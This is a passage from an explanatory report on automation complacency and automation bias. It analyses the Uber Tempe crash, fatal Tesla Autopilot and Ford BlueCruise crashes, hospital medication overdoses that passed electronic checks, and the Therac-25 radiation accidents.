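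Green objects mainly to the word "complacency". The board's report quotes a NASA definition that includes "self-satisfaction" and an "unjustified assumption" that all is well. Green argues that these are invisible mental states, and that the reasoning is circular because investigators infer complacency from the crash and then use it to explain the crash. He also asks how many laps the operator would have had to complete before her assumption became justified. In his own explanation, which leaves the word out, dozens of uneventful laps led her to watch less, a predictable effect of the task. He argues that calling this effect "complacency" turns it into a mental flaw in the operator.

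The charge of circularity applies to the NASA definition of complacency but not to the more usual one, too little checking, which the same footnote also gives. Investigators can measure how much an operator checked without knowing how the trip ended. The video would have shown Vasquez looking down for 26.5 seconds even if the car had not hit Herzberg. But Green is right that "complacency" only describes what Vasquez did. The explanation has to come from elsewhere, such as the 73 laps, the lack of a second operator and the cameras that nobody watched.

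The claim that the operator's behaviour was inevitable is less convincing. No one can watch a road for 73 laps without a lapse, but streaming a television programme is not that kind of lapse. The programme started a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that trip cannot have been the reason, though trust built up over earlier trips might have been. If Green is right that anyone would have stopped watching, the videos of Uber's other operators should show many of them doing something similar. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe, but no one has published such a comparison.

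Green also thinks that many or most ordinary drivers would have hit Herzberg, given her dark clothes, the poor light and the unlikely place to cross. The NTSB disagrees, calculating that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond. The lower figure allows for the bend in the road, which ended 243 feet from the point of impact. Stopping takes about 70 feet, which leaves 173 feet, or 2.7 seconds at 44 mph, so the board's lower figure seems cautious. In a police test at the scene, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. But he was driving at 5 mph and knew she would be there, so the test shows that Herzberg was visible but not that a driver would have noticed her in time.

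Green concludes that Vasquez's looking away made no difference to the outcome, yet he names Uber's failure to counter complacency as one of the two major causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross. If he is right about Vasquez, his case against Uber is weaker, because a second operator or a camera alarm would mainly have kept her eyes on the road. Green can reply that monitoring also slows the reactions of people who are looking, but then he needs evidence that Uber could have prevented that too.

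The board's findings on safety culture answer part of his complaint, because they attribute much of the problem to the company rather than to the operator's state of mind. The board found that Uber did not adequately recognise the risk of complacency or develop effective countermeasures, and that its safety culture helped to create the conditions for her long distraction. In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, applied the term to the company itself. He wrote that Uber had removed the second person because everything was going so well, and added, "Automation complacency!" In 2017, the board had already cited overreliance on automation in a fatal crash involving a consumer driver-assistance system.

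Green's objection to the order of the findings is harder to answer. He suspects the board chose the failure closest in time to the crash as the probable cause. But Herzberg's crossing was just as close, and the board put it fourth among the contributing factors. The board does not explain in its report how it separated the probable cause from the contributing factors. People who read only the first sentence of the finding will learn about the phone but not about Uber's decisions.

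When Uber resumed testing, it changed the safety drivers' task as well as their instructions. It put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed cameras that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also cut the maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph and confined the cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

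## Drivers who relied on driver-assistance systems

Only the car can check that a motorist whose own car steers and brakes is watching the road, because, unlike Uber's later test drivers, the motorist has no colleague or supervisor. In several fatal US crashes since 2016, this check failed to keep the driver watching, and the car hit something an attentive driver could have seen.

### What the car does and what it can miss

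Engineers call these systems "partial driving automation", or Level 2 on a widely used six-level scale. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows behind slower traffic, while lane centring steers between the painted lines. The driver must watch the road throughout and take over when the system can't handle the conditions. Examples include Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways.

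These systems can fail to respond to a vehicle stopped in the lane. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains why in Ford's case. Radar is good at measuring the speed of moving objects, but it also picks up signs and bridges, which the software can mistake for stopped cars. Braking hard for a bridge would endanger the traffic behind. Ford therefore designed its cruise control not to slow down for a stopped vehicle at speeds above 65 mph unless the sensors had earlier detected that vehicle moving.

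Automatic emergency braking is a separate function that still operates above 65 mph, but it requires high-confidence detection from the camera and radar combined. Ford told the board that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence level for a stationary car at night and at highway speed. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system but did not mention the 65 mph limit. A driver who had often seen the car stop behind a queue might easily assume that it would stop for a parked car too.

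### Two ways to check attention

One method is a sensor that measures torque, the twisting force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. In the Ford's hands-on mode, a warning appears after 15 seconds without torque. A driver can produce enough torque with one hand while reading a phone in the other, or by hanging a weight on the wheel. The sensor can also miss hands resting lightly on the wheel, so "seconds without hands on the wheel" usually means seconds without detectable torque. In one study the board cited, drivers received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. Some may have waited for the warning before touching the wheel, much as the Royal Majesty's officers waited for an alarm.

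The other method is to track the driver's eyes and head with a camera. This is more direct, but it depends on what the software counts as attention. Ford's system gave a warning after the driver looked away for five continuous seconds, and looking at the road for 0.2 seconds normally reset the timer. In principle, a driver could keep looking down for 4.8 seconds and up for 0.2 indefinitely without a warning, watching the road 4% of the time. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 530 feet (160 metres) during each look down.

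The camera sat on the steering column and could not detect objects above the wheel. In a vehicle of the same model, investigators asked a man to look at a phone he held on top of the wheel. The system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

### Williston, Culver City and Mountain View

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the trailer of a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, during which the steering-wheel sensor had detected force for 25 seconds. Neither Brown nor the car braked, although the US road-safety regulator calculated that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds before the crash.

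According to CarAdvice's *Fatal Tesla Autopilot crash due to ‘over-reliance on automation, lack of safeguards’*, the NTSB found that Autopilot had worked as programmed, because Tesla had not designed it to recognise a crossing truck. Tesla had intended it for highways with entry and exit ramps, but Brown could switch it on elsewhere. The board gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with Brown's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also found that Autopilot's design had permitted this overreliance by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods (Goldin, 2017, *NTSB Cites Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards*).

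In January 2018, another Tesla on Autopilot ran into a stationary fire truck in Culver City, California. Fortune (2019) reported that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 51 seconds of the last 13 minutes and 48 seconds, and not at all in the final 3 minutes and 41 seconds. It had shown four visual warnings and sounded one alarm. The manual said that drivers should "never" depend on the system to slow the car down, but the driver had not read it.

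Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died on 23 March 2018, five days after the Uber crash in Tempe. His Tesla Model X was approaching a highway exit in Mountain View, California, when Autopilot lost track of the lane lines and followed other lines into the paved wedge between the highway and the exit lane, according to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph without giving a collision warning or applying emergency braking. It had not detected Huang's hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash, and a strategy game was active on his phone.

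Huang had unusually specific evidence against trusting Autopilot. He had told relatives that it had steered towards the same spot before, and Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020) notes that the car's data showed him correcting it on earlier trips. If he remembered this and trusted the car anyway, that was automation bias. But he may have been too absorbed in a game to notice where he was, which would be complacency. Catching the error every time may also have made him more confident that he would catch it again.

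NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) begins its statement of probable cause with Autopilot steering the car out of its lane "due to system limitations", followed by Huang's distraction and overreliance. It lists the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. Tesla said the crash could have happened only if Huang "was not paying attention to the road", according to Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why the car left its lane. After the crash, Tesla made the hands-off warnings come sooner.

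### The regulator's analysis of 956 crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, closed its first investigation of Tesla's Autopilot for safety defects in January 2017 and opened another in August 2021, after Teslas had struck emergency vehicles. By June 2022 it had found that, in the crashes captured on video, drivers should have been able to see the emergency vehicles for an average of eight seconds before impact. Fortune (2022) reported that many of the drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required.

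NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or was irrelevant, or the evidence was unclear. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people.

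For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible:

| Time visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

At 70 mph, a car covers about 156 metres in five seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs roughly 120 metres to stop, so an attentive driver would probably have had room to stop in more than half of these crashes. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents for which NHTSA could identify the driver's response, the driver braked less than one second before impact or not at all, despite having met Tesla's criteria for engagement.

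The analysis is strong evidence that the check on attention was too weak, but it can't show how often Autopilot users stop watching, because drivers who looked up in time don't appear in a sample of crashes. It doesn't give a crash rate either, because Tesla receives data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record.

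In a further 111 crashes, the driver had apparently switched off automatic steering by turning the wheel, without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. This resembles the mode confusion aboard Asiana 214. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after automatic steering disengaged.

NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that had few limits on its use. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control. Design or marketing seems to affect what drivers believe. In a survey of owners of three makes, cited by the NTSB, the share comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the make.

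In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model equipped with Autopilot after concluding that the system's controls might be insufficient "in certain circumstances". The remedy was a software update. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 because of the recall, but immediately opened another into whether the update was adequate, since cars that had received it had also crashed.

### Two BlueCruise crashes in 2024

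On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, at almost 75 mph. The Honda's driver died. He had been drinking heavily, which may be why he had stopped in the middle lane. The road was lit and straight, and the Honda was visible from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds at that speed. A driver ahead of the Ford had changed lanes to avoid it.

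The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each look at the road reset the system's timer, and the system classified him as attentive. It had warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, both times after he had looked away for at least five seconds.

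The board estimated that the San Antonio driver had looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, although his first long look away must have begun slightly before that period. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, requires a warning when short looks away add up to ten seconds within 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. A system built to that standard might have given him another warning. He later told Ford, perhaps sincerely, that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

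The second crash was in Philadelphia on 3 March, at 3:16 a.m. A Mach-E travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit a car whose driver had stopped to help a broken-down vehicle. The drivers of both stationary cars died. The board estimated the Mach-E driver's blood alcohol at about twice the legal limit. The camera recorded her as looking at the road for the last five seconds, but an image from two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the wheel.

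The board attributed both drivers' distraction to overreliance on the automation. The evidence for this is stronger in the San Antonio crash. People read screens in ordinary cars too, but studies cited by the board found that they look away for longer when partial automation is on. In Philadelphia, alcohol, speed and a phone could explain the crash without overreliance. The board says that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash, but it acknowledges elsewhere in the report that it had no information on how well the Philadelphia driver knew BlueCruise.

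### Driver and design in the NTSB's findings

The NTSB named the driver's overreliance in the probable cause of all five crashes, but it treated the system's faults less consistently.

| Crash | Fault in the system | Where the NTSB placed it |
|---|---|---|
| Williston | Design allowed prolonged disengagement | Contributing factor |
| Culver City | Design allowed the driver to disengage | Probable cause |
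| Mountain View | Steered out of its lane | Probable cause |
| Mountain View | Monitored the driver ineffectively | Contributing factor |
| San Antonio | Could not detect and respond to a stationary car | Contributing factor |
| Philadelphia | Allowed excessive speed | Contributing factor |

The wording for Culver City comes from CleanTechnica's *NTSB Faults Driver & Autopilot In Fire Truck Crash*. The board criticised the weaknesses in Ford's camera monitoring at length in its findings, but did not include them in the probable cause or contributing factors of either BlueCruise crash. It may have been more lenient because Ford's system improved on torque sensing alone, but it gave no reason in the report.

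Ford says that BlueCruise is not fully autonomous and that the system monitors drivers to make sure they watch the road, according to Newsday. Ford defended its braking design to the NTSB as a balance between missed hazards and false alarms. Tesla had also emphasised the driver's responsibility. In 2025, a Florida jury only partly accepted that defence in a case over a crash at Key Largo. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy did not think the updated version of BlueCruise would have prevented the two Ford crashes, Shepardson reported.

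The board asked Ford to make its system add up short looks away from the road and distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone, and asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car with partial automation. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026, but the United States has no performance standard for such warnings. Thomas Chapman, a member of the board, accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership".

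Starting in September 2029, a US rule will require most new vehicles to have automatic emergency braking that avoids stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least activates at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that braking from 146 feet away would have reduced the impact speed in the San Antonio crash from 74 mph to about 39 mph, even if the driver had never looked up.

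## Medication overdoses that passed every electronic check

In a hospital, several people and machines handle a prescription before the patient gets the drug, and each might catch an earlier mistake. In 2013, the staff and machines at a San Francisco hospital all let through an order for 38½ antibiotic tablets for a teenager who should have received one.

### From the doctor to the patient

Hospitals differ in the details, but an electronic order typically goes through these stages:

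| Stage | What happens | What could reveal a wrong dose in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A doctor types the drug and dose into the patient's electronic record | The doctor rereading the order |
| Dose alert | Software compares the dose with stored limits | A limit for that drug, if the hospital has set one |
| Pharmacy review | A pharmacist reads and approves the order | The pharmacist's knowledge of normal doses |
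| Dispensing | A technician or robot packs the drug | A technician noticing an odd quantity |
| Barcode scan | A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and software compares both with the order | Nothing |
| Administration | The nurse gives the drug | The nurse's own sense of what is normal |

The barcode scan catches a nurse who has picked up the wrong packet or gone to the wrong bed, but it can't catch a wrong order, because it checks against the order itself. The packets usually match what the doctor typed, whether or not the order is correct, so the software might confirm 99 of every 100 correct orders and 99 of every 100 wrong ones. In that case, a nurse who thought before the scan that there was a one in five chance of a mistake in the order should still think so afterward.

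### One tablet becomes 38½

Pablo Garcia, 16, was in the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. He had a rare genetic disease and was due to take one dose of the common antibiotic Septra that evening, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare*. Most of the public information about the case comes from Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine at UCSF, who interviewed the people involved for his book *The Digital Doctor*.

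Doctors often prescribe for children by weight, in milligrams of drug per kilogram, and Garcia weighed 38.6 kg. Salber explains in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* that a pharmacist asked the junior doctor to change the dose in her first order to 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. She typed "160", but the software had kept the unit from her earlier entry, milligrams per kilogram.

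- She meant 160 mg, or one tablet.
- She ordered 160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg, or about 38½ tablets.

The doctor had in effect prescribed one tablet for every kilogram that Garcia weighed. She had typed the number she intended, so rereading it would only have reassured her. The mistake was in the unit beside it, which was set to milligrams per kilogram and required an entry of about 4.1. Like an autopilot's mode, the unit setting was easy to overlook. She was correcting the order at a pharmacist's request, so one safety check had created the opportunity for the error.

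The Hospitalist reports that the system flagged the dose at each point, and that people let it stand because "essentially, everyone trusted the EHR", the electronic health record. This can't be the whole explanation, because staff who accepted the order dismissed alerts from the same system. *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), by a surgeon who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel, lists the causes from the hospital's own analysis, including alarm fatigue, an overly complex ordering program, and a satellite pharmacy that was too busy and prone to distractions.

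The order then went to a robot that takes pills off shelves and seals them in barcoded packets. Rough Type, the blog of the technology writer Nicholas Carr, quotes Wachter's account. The hospital had bought the robot in 2010 for $7 million. A pharmacist there told Wachter that pharmacists no longer checked its work, "because the idea is you're paying so much money because it's so accurate".

The robot again packed exactly what the order specified. Skeptical Scalpel thinks that 20 years earlier, a pharmacist counting out 38½ tablets for a single dose would probably have questioned it. That is plausible, though it can't be tested. When the hospital automated the counting, it eliminated miscounts but also removed a person who would have seen how many tablets were in the dose.

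Brooke Levitt was the last person who could have stopped the overdose. She had worked at the hospital as a nurse for ten months and was filling in on an unfamiliar ward. The dose seemed large to her. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she considered asking the head nurse but decided against it because the head nurse was busy. She then scanned the first packet, and the system confirmed a dose of 39 tablets. She wondered whether Garcia was in a research programme. Garcia had reason to accept the dose because his mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the colonoscopy.

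The tablets filled half a cup, and he swallowed them all. Hours later he had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived. Levitt told Wachter that she had thought "what a good kid he is to take all of these pills", and then began to cry.

Levitt's decision fits the definition of automation bias well. She had noticed the contrary evidence but gave more weight to a scan that could not show whether the order was right. However, she had decided not to disturb the head nurse before she scanned anything, so the scan may have settled a doubt that she had put aside for other reasons, such as being new to the ward. The hospital's analysis also mentions a culture that may have discouraged people from questioning authority or the computer.

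In an interview with UCSF (2015), Wachter described the computer system as "acting partly as the perpetrator rather than the savior". The system was only partly to blame, because it flagged the dose and people who knew what a normal dose looked like dismissed the warnings.

### Warnings that doctors learn to click past

Alarm fatigue, usually called "alert fatigue" in hospitals, is a predictable response to frequent warnings that rarely matter. If a doctor sees 20 warnings a day and one in 500 would prevent serious harm, she sees an important one about every 25 working days, after she has dismissed 499 others, mostly with good reason.

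Studies put the share of drug interaction warnings that doctors overrode at about 88% in 2002 and 95% in 2014. Those figures are old and don't cover dose warnings. A high rate is not in itself evidence of carelessness, because a doctor is right to ignore a warning about two drugs that a patient has taken together safely for years. It is a concern if the overridden warnings include the dangerous ones.

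PSNet, the US government's patient-safety website, summarises a study of antibiotic prescriptions with overridden alerts. The researchers found that these prescriptions were associated with dosing errors, and that in many cases the overdose reached the patient and caused symptoms. They used the results to remove some of the useless alerts.

Overriding a single warning can also let through an error that other people have missed. CRICO's *10-fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient, Death Results* (2011) describes a woman who moved to a rehabilitation hospital with a medication list that gave ten times the correct dose of digoxin, a heart drug. The admitting doctor did not recognise that the dose was too high, and a pharmacist overrode a maximum-dose warning. She recovered from the overdose at another hospital but died six weeks later of kidney failure and heart disease. Her family blamed the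 digoxin, and the case was settled out of court, so it is uncertain how much the overdose contributed to her death.

Some dangerous orders produce no warning, so hospitals can't solve the problem just by switching warnings off. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a 2026 report on a survey of Swiss doctors, includes complaints about both too many alerts and missing ones. One doctor wrote that the system accepted dangerously high doses for newborn babies. Another had reactivated a paused order for a strong opioid without knowing that a junior colleague had set the wrong dose, and said that a warning "would have been very helpful". The survey shows that these problems still occur, but not how often, because doctors chose which incidents to report.

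Patient Safety Solutions' *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing* (2021) reports that hospital ordering systems' average score on allergy warnings rose from 92.9% in 2009 to 98.4% in 2018, while their average score on a group of more advanced checks rose from 29.6% to only 46.1%. A doctor who gets reliable allergy warnings might reasonably assume that the other checks are as good, and take the lack of a warning to mean that an order is safe. A case commentary on PSNet recommends that hospitals start with a few types of alert, because it is hard to decide which to remove once a system produces too many.

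### When the screen and the paper disagree

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices Canada analysed a case in which a nurse saw two conflicting records and believed the electronic one. A doctor had written an order for 300 mg of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, for a patient who had just started having seizures. Someone in the pharmacy typed "DIL" into the computer, was interrupted, and then ordered 300 mg of diltiazem, a heart drug.

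On the ward, a nurse's colleague had correctly copied "Dilantin" by hand onto the patient's medication record. When the nurse went to collect the drug, the nurse noticed that the screen of the computerised dispensing cabinet did not match the record but accepted the screen as correct, according to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*. By the next morning the patient's blood pressure and heart rate had fallen significantly, and staff found the error.

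This is a clearer case of automation bias than Garcia's, because the nurse noticed the conflict and chose the machine's version. The choice had some logic, since people make mistakes when copying by hand and the doctor might have changed the order since. But the screen only displayed what someone in the pharmacy had entered, so the nurse was comparing one person's entry with another's. Checking the original order would have resolved the conflict.

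Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) describes a similar case involving an insulin overdose. A doctor who rarely prescribed insulin saw "U-100" in a new patient's records and mistook it for the dose. It means that the liquid contains 100 units per millilitre. The pharmacy system had no upper limit for insulin and did not prompt the pharmacist to take a second look. Unlike in the earlier case, the nurse checked the old records herself after giving the drug.

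The nurse was surprised to receive a syringe of 100 units. She scanned the patient's wristband and the drug and checked the electronic record. Everything matched because it all came from the doctor's order. She gave the injection but was still uneasy, so she checked the patient's earlier records and found that his usual dose was 10 units. She tested his blood sugar and gave him concentrated glucose in time to prevent serious harm. Patient Safety Solutions calls this a near miss, although the patient received the whole overdose.

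Kate Goddard and colleagues measured how often people give up a correct decision because of a computer, which cases like these don't show. They gave clinicians 20 invented prescribing cases, recorded their decisions, and then showed them simulated computer advice that was sometimes wrong. The advice improved 13.1% of the decisions, but in 5.2% of cases clinicians switched from a correct decision to a wrong one, for a net improvement of about eight cases in 100. A real system that is wrong less often would presumably help more, though its users might also check it less.

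A jury convicted RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, over a patient's death. In December 2017 she needed Versed, a sedative, and typed "VE" into a dispensing cabinet, but Versed did not come up because the cabinet listed drugs by their generic names. She used the override, which let her take drugs not listed for the patient, and removed vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. The vial's cap carried a warning that it contained a paralysing agent. Vaught may have trusted the search result too much, but she had bypassed the check most likely to stop her, whereas Levitt and the insulin nurse had completed their electronic checks and were wrongly reassured by them.

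### A mixing machine with nothing to compare

Errors can also occur after a doctor has ordered the right dose. In October 2010, a hospital near Chicago was feeding Genesis Burkett, a six-week-old baby, through a drip. The doctor ordered 14.7 milliequivalents of sodium, but the bag contained 982, about 67 times as much.

The hospital's doctors sent most orders to the pharmacy electronically. But according to *Medication error case settles for $8.25 million prior to trial*, the machine that mixed custom drip bags was not connected to that system, so a technician retyped the order by hand and made a mistake. Courthouse News' *$8 Million Settlement for Baby's Death* reports that the machine's alert system, which might have caught the mistake, was not active. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the hospital acknowledged that the cause was a data entry error.

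A pharmacist who checked the finished bag did not notice the error. The mixing software had printed a label with the true amount of sodium, but somebody covered it with another label showing the amount the doctor had ordered. The nurse who started the drip therefore could not see that anything was wrong.

The best evidence of the overdose came a few hours later, when a blood test showed too much sodium. The doctor who read it assumed the result was a mistake and ordered a non-urgent repeat. Eight hours passed without a second result, and the baby's heart stopped. The doctor gave a correct electronic result too little weight, so automation bias does not describe this failure. Unexpected laboratory results are often mistakes, but repeating the test at once would have taken very little effort.

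A pharmacist in Pennsylvania, Sara Frey, caught a similar error by inspecting a solution that had passed its barcode scan. According to Patient Safety Authority's *I AM Patient Safety 2023* (2023), she took an extra moment to check the salt solution, which was for an infant, because she knew the harm a mistake could do. The order was for 0.22% sodium chloride, but staff had made the solution with 23% sodium chloride, more than 100 times too strong. A fault in the program had let them scan the wrong ingredients without an error message. The account comes from an award citation, so it does not show how many such errors pharmacists miss.

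### Four days of chemotherapy in four hours

On 31 July 2006, Denise Melanson, a 43-year-old cancer patient in Alberta, Canada, went home from a clinic with a portable pump that was supposed to give her 5,250 mg of the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil over four days. ISMP Canada's *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007) does not name her, but Medical News Today links the report to her death.

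The pump needed a rate in millilitres per hour, and the doctor's order gave only milligrams. The nurse therefore had to work out the rate:

1. 5,250 mg ÷ 4 days = 1,312.5 mg a day
2. 1,312.5 mg ÷ about 45.6 mg per millilitre = 28.8 mL a day
3. 28.8 mL ÷ 24 hours = 1.2 mL an hour

The nurse did not divide by 24 and set the pump to 28.8 mL an hour. The pharmacy's label seemed to confirm the result because it showed the daily rate, 28.8 mL, more prominently than the hourly rate, which followed in brackets. A second nurse, on the way to another task and unable to find a calculator, did the calculation on paper and left out the same step.

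Both nurses could have caught the mistake with a rough estimate. The bag held about 130 mL, so at nearly 30 mL an hour it would be empty in four or five hours. The pump had the data to calculate this, but it did not display the infusion time and had no upper limit on the rate. The first nurse was new to the unit and had never set up a four-day infusion of this drug. A rate of 28.8 mL an hour was normal for other drugs the clinic gave.

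The pump started beeping that evening, and Melanson found that the bag was empty. There was no antidote. She died on 22 August.

The pump had not recommended a rate, so this was not a case of nurses trusting a wrong output. ISMP Canada found something close to automation complacency in the clinic as a whole, where staff thought their systems were safe because they knew of few or no serious incidents. Yet its researchers found seven similar cases elsewhere, all fatal, but information about them was hard to find or unavailable.

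The analysis identifies 16 causal factors and blames none of the staff, partly because its method assumes that anyone in the same circumstances would have done the same. This assumption leads to useful recommendations, but it also means the analysis could not have found a nurse careless. The evidence on design does not depend on that assumption. Two nurses made the same slip within minutes, and a change to the label or the pump's display would probably have exposed it.

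The clinic removed the daily rate from its labels and began keeping patients for an hour after starting a pump so that another nurse could check it. At 28.8 mL an hour, Melanson would have received a quarter of the drug in that hour, which is a full day's dose but far less dangerous than all of it. ISMP Canada also asked manufacturers to build pumps that block excessive rates. In 2021, ISMP Canada was again analysing reports of severe harm and death involving portable pumps.

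### What electronic prescribing has prevented

Paper orders had caused errors very like Melanson's. PSNet's *Medication Overdose* recounts the 1994 death of Betsy Lehman, a health columnist for The Boston Globe. Her doctor ordered 4 grams of a cancer drug per square metre of body surface "over four days", meaning the total dose, but staff gave her that amount on each of the four days. Another patient received the same overdose around the same time and survived.

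Melanson's electronic order was clearer. It gave both the daily dose and the four-day total, and nobody misread it. The error happened the next time a person had to convert one figure into another. Electronic systems also eliminate illegible handwriting. Wachter says that getting a drug to a patient with paper orders could take up to 50 steps, each another chance to miscopy something.

Machines that dispense drugs can reduce errors as well. *Effect of automated drug distribution systems on medication error rates*, a 2014 study of a ward for elderly patients, found that mismatches between the drugs ordered and the drugs given fell by more than half after the hospital introduced such machines. Other changes on the ward may have contributed. A mismatch rate also does not count wrong orders that were filled as written, so it would not have included Garcia's 38½ tablets.

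Children's doses usually depend on weight, and calculating them is a common source of error. Jones and Franklin, of Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority and a Washington-area research centre, write that electronic ordering can reduce such errors, but that hospitals don't always set it up to do so. Bokser had warned in *A Weighty Mistake* (2013) that electronic ordering could lead to automation complacency.

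A review of prescribing errors at UCSF from the 2023 and 2024 financial years again found typing mistakes and wrongly selected doses among the causes, and some patients suffered kidney injury or other organ damage. Gupta (2026) cites the case of De'Markus Page, a two-year-old who died in 2024 from an overdose of potassium phosphate after a hospital missed a decimal point.

Wachter still thinks the technology makes care safer on balance, and told GBH that "the old days were pretty bad". He would not choose a hospital without electronic records and barcodes, but he would be wary of one that had just installed a new system, because it can take months or years to find the faults.

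## Radiation overdoses the treatment computer did not show

Radiotherapy staff can't see the dose they give, unlike the nurse who gave Pablo Garcia 38½ tablets. They rely on computers to work out how much radiation a patient should receive and to show how much has been delivered. The Therac-25, a Canadian treatment machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, in several cases while its display showed an underdose or no dose. In later accidents in Panama and France, staff trusted a computer's calculation of how long to leave the beam on.

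Doses here are in gray, the unit of absorbed radiation. A typical single treatment delivers about 2 gray, and 5 gray to the whole body kills about half of those exposed.

### One machine, two beams

Leveson and Turner pieced together the main account of the Therac-25 accidents, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits and regulators' files. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents, so outsiders know little about how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), wrote and tested the software.

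The machine accelerated electrons. For a tumour near the skin, it aimed them at the patient, and magnets spread the narrow beam to a safe concentration. For a deeper tumour, it fired them at a target that converted them into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the electron current. Without the target and filter in place, that current would give the patient an enormous dose.

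The equipment for each kind of beam sat on a turntable. A third turntable position held a mirror and a light, which showed the operator where the beam would land. The machine was not supposed to fire in that position, so that position had no dose sensor.

The earlier Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if something was wrong. AECL left much of this work to software on the Therac-25. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure.

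### Eight seconds at Tyler

On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, was setting up an electron treatment for a man who had had a tumour removed from his back. She typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common mistake because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return until she reached the bottom of the screen. The screen showed the prescription as "verified" and the beam as ready.

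Leveson and Turner explain what the software was doing, based on AECL's own description:

1. When the operator first reached the bottom of the screen, the program treated the prescription as complete. It loaded the settings for an X-ray beam and began adjusting a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. She changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up.
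3. The program looked for changes only while it was setting the first magnet, so it missed the correction and kept the X-ray settings.
4. Another part of the program, running at the same time, read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.

The screen showed the corrected prescription, but the beam settings no longer matched the turntable. Programmers call this kind of fault a "race condition" because the result depends on which of two simultaneous processes finishes first. The doctor had prescribed 1.8 gray, but later simulations suggested that the patient received 165 to 250 gray in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across.

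The fault gave two men overdoses three weeks apart, and both died. Each time, the same operator had made and corrected the same typing mistake. A slower typist would not have triggered the fault, but she typed quickly because she had done the job for some time. The centre had treated more than 500 patients before the first overdose.

### The 256th pass at Yakima

The overdose at Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987 had a different cause. The operator had turned the turntable to the mirror position to check how the patient was lying. He then pressed a "set" button, or typed the command, to move it back for treatment.

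During setup, the program ran the same test several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. Another routine checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter occupied a single byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check.

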